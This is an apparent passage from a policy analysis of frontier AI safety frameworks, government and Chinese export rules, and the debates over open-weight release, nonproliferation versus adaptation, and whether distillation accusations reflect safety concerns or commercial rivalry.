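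OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model rated High, and suitable security while it develops the model. METR notes that for a Critical model, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity.

By then OpenAI had already started rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company's new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished replacement by early December, so version 2 is still the best public guide to its thresholds.

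Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 when METR compared the policies in December 2025. A model reaches the framework's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. This is close to the definition of marginal risk. It is harder to test than a threshold based on what a novice can do, because it requires estimating how many people would try and how much damage they would cause.

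METR also found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight set conditions for halting its development. Anthropic's earlier policy set both. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says the new version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The blogger thezvi reproduces his list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

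### What governments require

| Measure | What it asks for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models | The Act's duties apply; signing the Code is voluntary |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | In force |
| US advisory on distillation | Detect and frustrate unauthorised copying | Recommendations only |
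| US sanctions on distillers | Penalties for the companies involved | Not adopted when last reported, in September |
| US rule on remote access to chips | A licence for large data centres that serve Chinese and certain other companies | Issued on 16 November; takes effect on official publication |
| China's interim registration | Register listed technology before exporting it | In force since 16 October |
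| China's additions to its export-control list | Ban some AI exports and license others | Still a draft |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under the AI Act's original timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The Code of Practice offers developers one way to comply. As quoted by METR, it requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must therefore decide in advance what would count as a more dangerous model.

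California's law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whereas the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would put them above the EU's compute threshold but below California's, even though some of the resulting models are among the most capable that anyone can download.

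A federal law could replace much of this state regulation. thezvi describes a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would override much state law, and doubts that it would be better than passing nothing. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the pace of development. Mathur explains that regulators could block a model's release, or even its training, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

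The US government's September advisory on distillation recommends defences but creates no penalties. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that efforts to sanction the companies responsible had produced no official measures. It also describes how developers can get around account bans by buying records of conversations from services whose users had legitimate access to an American model.

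The newest US measure, described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), restricts computing power. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for chips that would give companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Running at 40% of their maximum speed for a year, 750 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations, half as many as the largest Chinese training runs used. The rule could therefore slow independent training and large-scale distillation. It would hardly affect anyone running a downloaded model, since even Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights fit on a few dozen chips.

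### China's draft export controls

China's proposal could affect open release more than any of these measures, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. The proposal would ban exports of six AI technologies and require export licences for 17, according to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans would cover certain tools for generating and disguising malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would require a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

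A large model's core technology would also need one if the model met any of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures that could include performance, usage or safety

The licence would cover weights, key checkpoints, source code, network design and training methods, so the same rule would restrict both finished models and know-how.

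None of these bans or licences has taken effect. The comment period closed on 15 November, and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still described them as a draft on 1 December. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, but JT&N stresses that registration is not a licence and does not put a technology on the controlled list. Akin says the scope of the registration duty is still unsettled.

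It is unclear how much the final rules would slow open releases. The ministry has promised streamlined procedures for open-source AI, including automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville asks whether these licences would be extra paperwork or a new means of control. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the restrictions would not cover access through websites and apps, so they would not stop foreigners from using hosted Chinese models.

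The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the consultation, although nobody has shown that the draft influenced the date. ChinaTalk points out that developers could also design models just under the 2-trillion limit. Size is also a poor measure of a model's danger. No DeepSeek model had reached the limit by October, yet DeepSeek V4.1-Flash outscored Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test of exploit development.

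### Should open release stop at a line?

Supporters of a limit on publishing model weights argue that publication is the one decision a developer can never reverse, even if better elicitation methods later make the model more dangerous. They conclude that a developer should stop publishing weights once a model could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, even if most of its users are honest.

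Their opponents reply that the benefits are also large and that a limit would deny those benefits to people who have done nothing wrong. Open weights let a hospital inspect old software without sending it to a foreign company. Researchers need them to study how models work and how safeguards fail. Shivam adds that open weights give businesses more control over their data and costs. Customers who rely on hosted models can also lose access overnight, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. Opponents also argue that withholding one model achieves nothing while a similar one is available elsewhere.

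Supporters of the proposed limit can accept that most of these benefits are real, because nearly all of them come from models well below it. The point about similar models is a reason for developers to agree on a common limit rather than have none. But a common limit is hard to enforce across rival countries, and a developer that ignored it would attract users the others had turned away.

It also matters whether a developer's limit is relative or fixed. Moonshot aims not to extend the frontier of cyber capability, so its limit moves whenever the frontier does. A developer could follow it and still publish a model with any cyber capability that another model already had. A fixed limit, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, would not move, but it would become harder to maintain each year as the cost of building such a model fell.

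The case for a fixed limit is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Defenders can use an exploit-finding model to repair the same flaws that attackers would use, whereas detailed help with a pathogen gives a hospital much less protection. Opponents of a limit should be swayed if a laboratory trial found that novices using 2026 open-weight models completed the work far more often than a control group. Supporters should reconsider if independent tests found that filtering kept dangerous biology out of a frontier-sized model even after a million dollars of fine-tuning. In cybersecurity, it would be most useful to know whether organisations with open-weight models fix their flaws before attackers exploit them.

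### Restrict the spread, or use the delay?

A second disagreement is about how long anyone can keep a dangerous capability scarce. Advocates of nonproliferation want governments to track advanced chips, and developers to secure model weights and strengthen safeguards, so that terrorists never get a model with that capability. They reason that some people would certainly try to use such a model in an attack, and that even one successful attack could kill millions.

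Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts the danger but rejects permanent restriction. She distinguishes the frontier, meaning whatever the best model can do at the time, from a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Reaching the frontier costs more over time, so a government can watch the few companies that can afford it, but the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly. To contain a fixed capability, a government would have to watch more people and smaller computers every year, and its monitoring would become more intrusive and less effective.

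Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that the real nuclear system has been easier to enforce because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. It has still required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* raises the concern that nobody can detect misuse of a model running on someone's own hardware, so safeguards copied from the nuclear system are no longer enough.

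She instead proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which defenders know what is coming. They could help infrastructure companies rebuild their security, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for adaptation as a complement to limits on what models can do.

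Suppose that forecasters see a capability coming W months before a frontier model has it, that an open-weight model follows L months later, and that restrictions add D months. If defenders need A months to prepare, the period in which attackers have the advantage lasts

A − (W + L + D)

months, or zero if the result is negative. With W = 3 and L = 6, defenders who need 12 months to overhaul their software are exposed for 3 months, and a 3-month restriction would protect them completely. If a biological defence takes 36 months, the same restriction only cuts the exposure from 27 months to 24. These numbers are invented, but they show that a delay is worth most when it lets defenders finish, and that better forecasting is worth just as much as the same number of months of delay.

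Advocates of restriction can answer that the buffer may be far too short in biology and that governments rarely prepare for disasters that haven't happened. They can also argue that security or chip controls are certain to delay someone, while a year of planned adaptation might produce only reports. Toner concedes much of this, admitting that her approach could fail if several threats arrived at once, or if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also supports keeping new frontier models private for a time, and observes that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two.

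The two sides still differ on where to spend additional money and how intrusive controls may become. Evidence that chip controls or better security had widened the gap between frontier and open-weight models for several years would support restriction. If the cost of reproducing a fixed dangerous capability kept falling tenfold a year despite those controls, adaptation would be the better investment. Progress on defence is easier to measure than either side implies. Governments could track the share of DNA orders that companies screen and the number of days hospitals take to install an urgent software fix. If those figures did not improve in the time between a dangerous capability first appearing and becoming widely available, adaptation would be failing too.

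### Safety or rivalry?

American companies and officials say that distillation and theft endanger the public because the copied models lack the original safeguards. Distillation and theft also cost those companies money and help a rival country, so critics suspect that the safety argument is a pretext for protecting a market.

They have good grounds for suspicion. Tom's Hardware notes that leading US companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars and that cheap open-weight copies threaten their business. Critics also accuse these companies of training their own models on pirated books, and the South China Morning Post claims that the US company Thinking Machines used outputs from a Moonshot model as early training data. China says the accusations could serve as a pretext for containing its AI industry. In his essay, Amodei openly combines the two motives, arguing both for careful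 development and for not letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

The companies' defenders point to decisions that cost the companies money. As thezvi reports, Amodei's list includes strict biology filters, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei concedes that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Refusing to sell, for example, gives up revenue but also makes it harder for a competitor to copy the product.

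China's government has mixed motives too. Its commerce ministry says the draft export controls are meant to prevent misuse by non-state actors, but ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly about intellectual property. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping treated intellectual property as part of national security. If neither government separates commercial advantage from security, outsiders can't expect to divide their policies into sincere and cynical ones.

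Motive also doesn't settle whether a claim is true. A company can profit from a correct accusation, and a safeguard can protect the public as well as the company's revenue. A more useful test is whether the proposed measure depends on how dangerous a model is. A rule against distilling any American model, including one that only writes marketing copy, mainly protects business. Requiring strong safeguards on any model with dangerous cyber skills, regardless of who made it or how they trained it, is easier to defend as a safety measure.

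The accusers could strengthen their case by giving independent auditors the account records behind their attributions, and by funding the missing experiment, which would train the same student model with and without the teacher's answers. If the answers added much dangerous skill, sceptics would have to take the safety argument seriously whatever the companies' motives. If they added little, or if US officials tolerated the same practice between American companies, rivalry would better explain the accusations.
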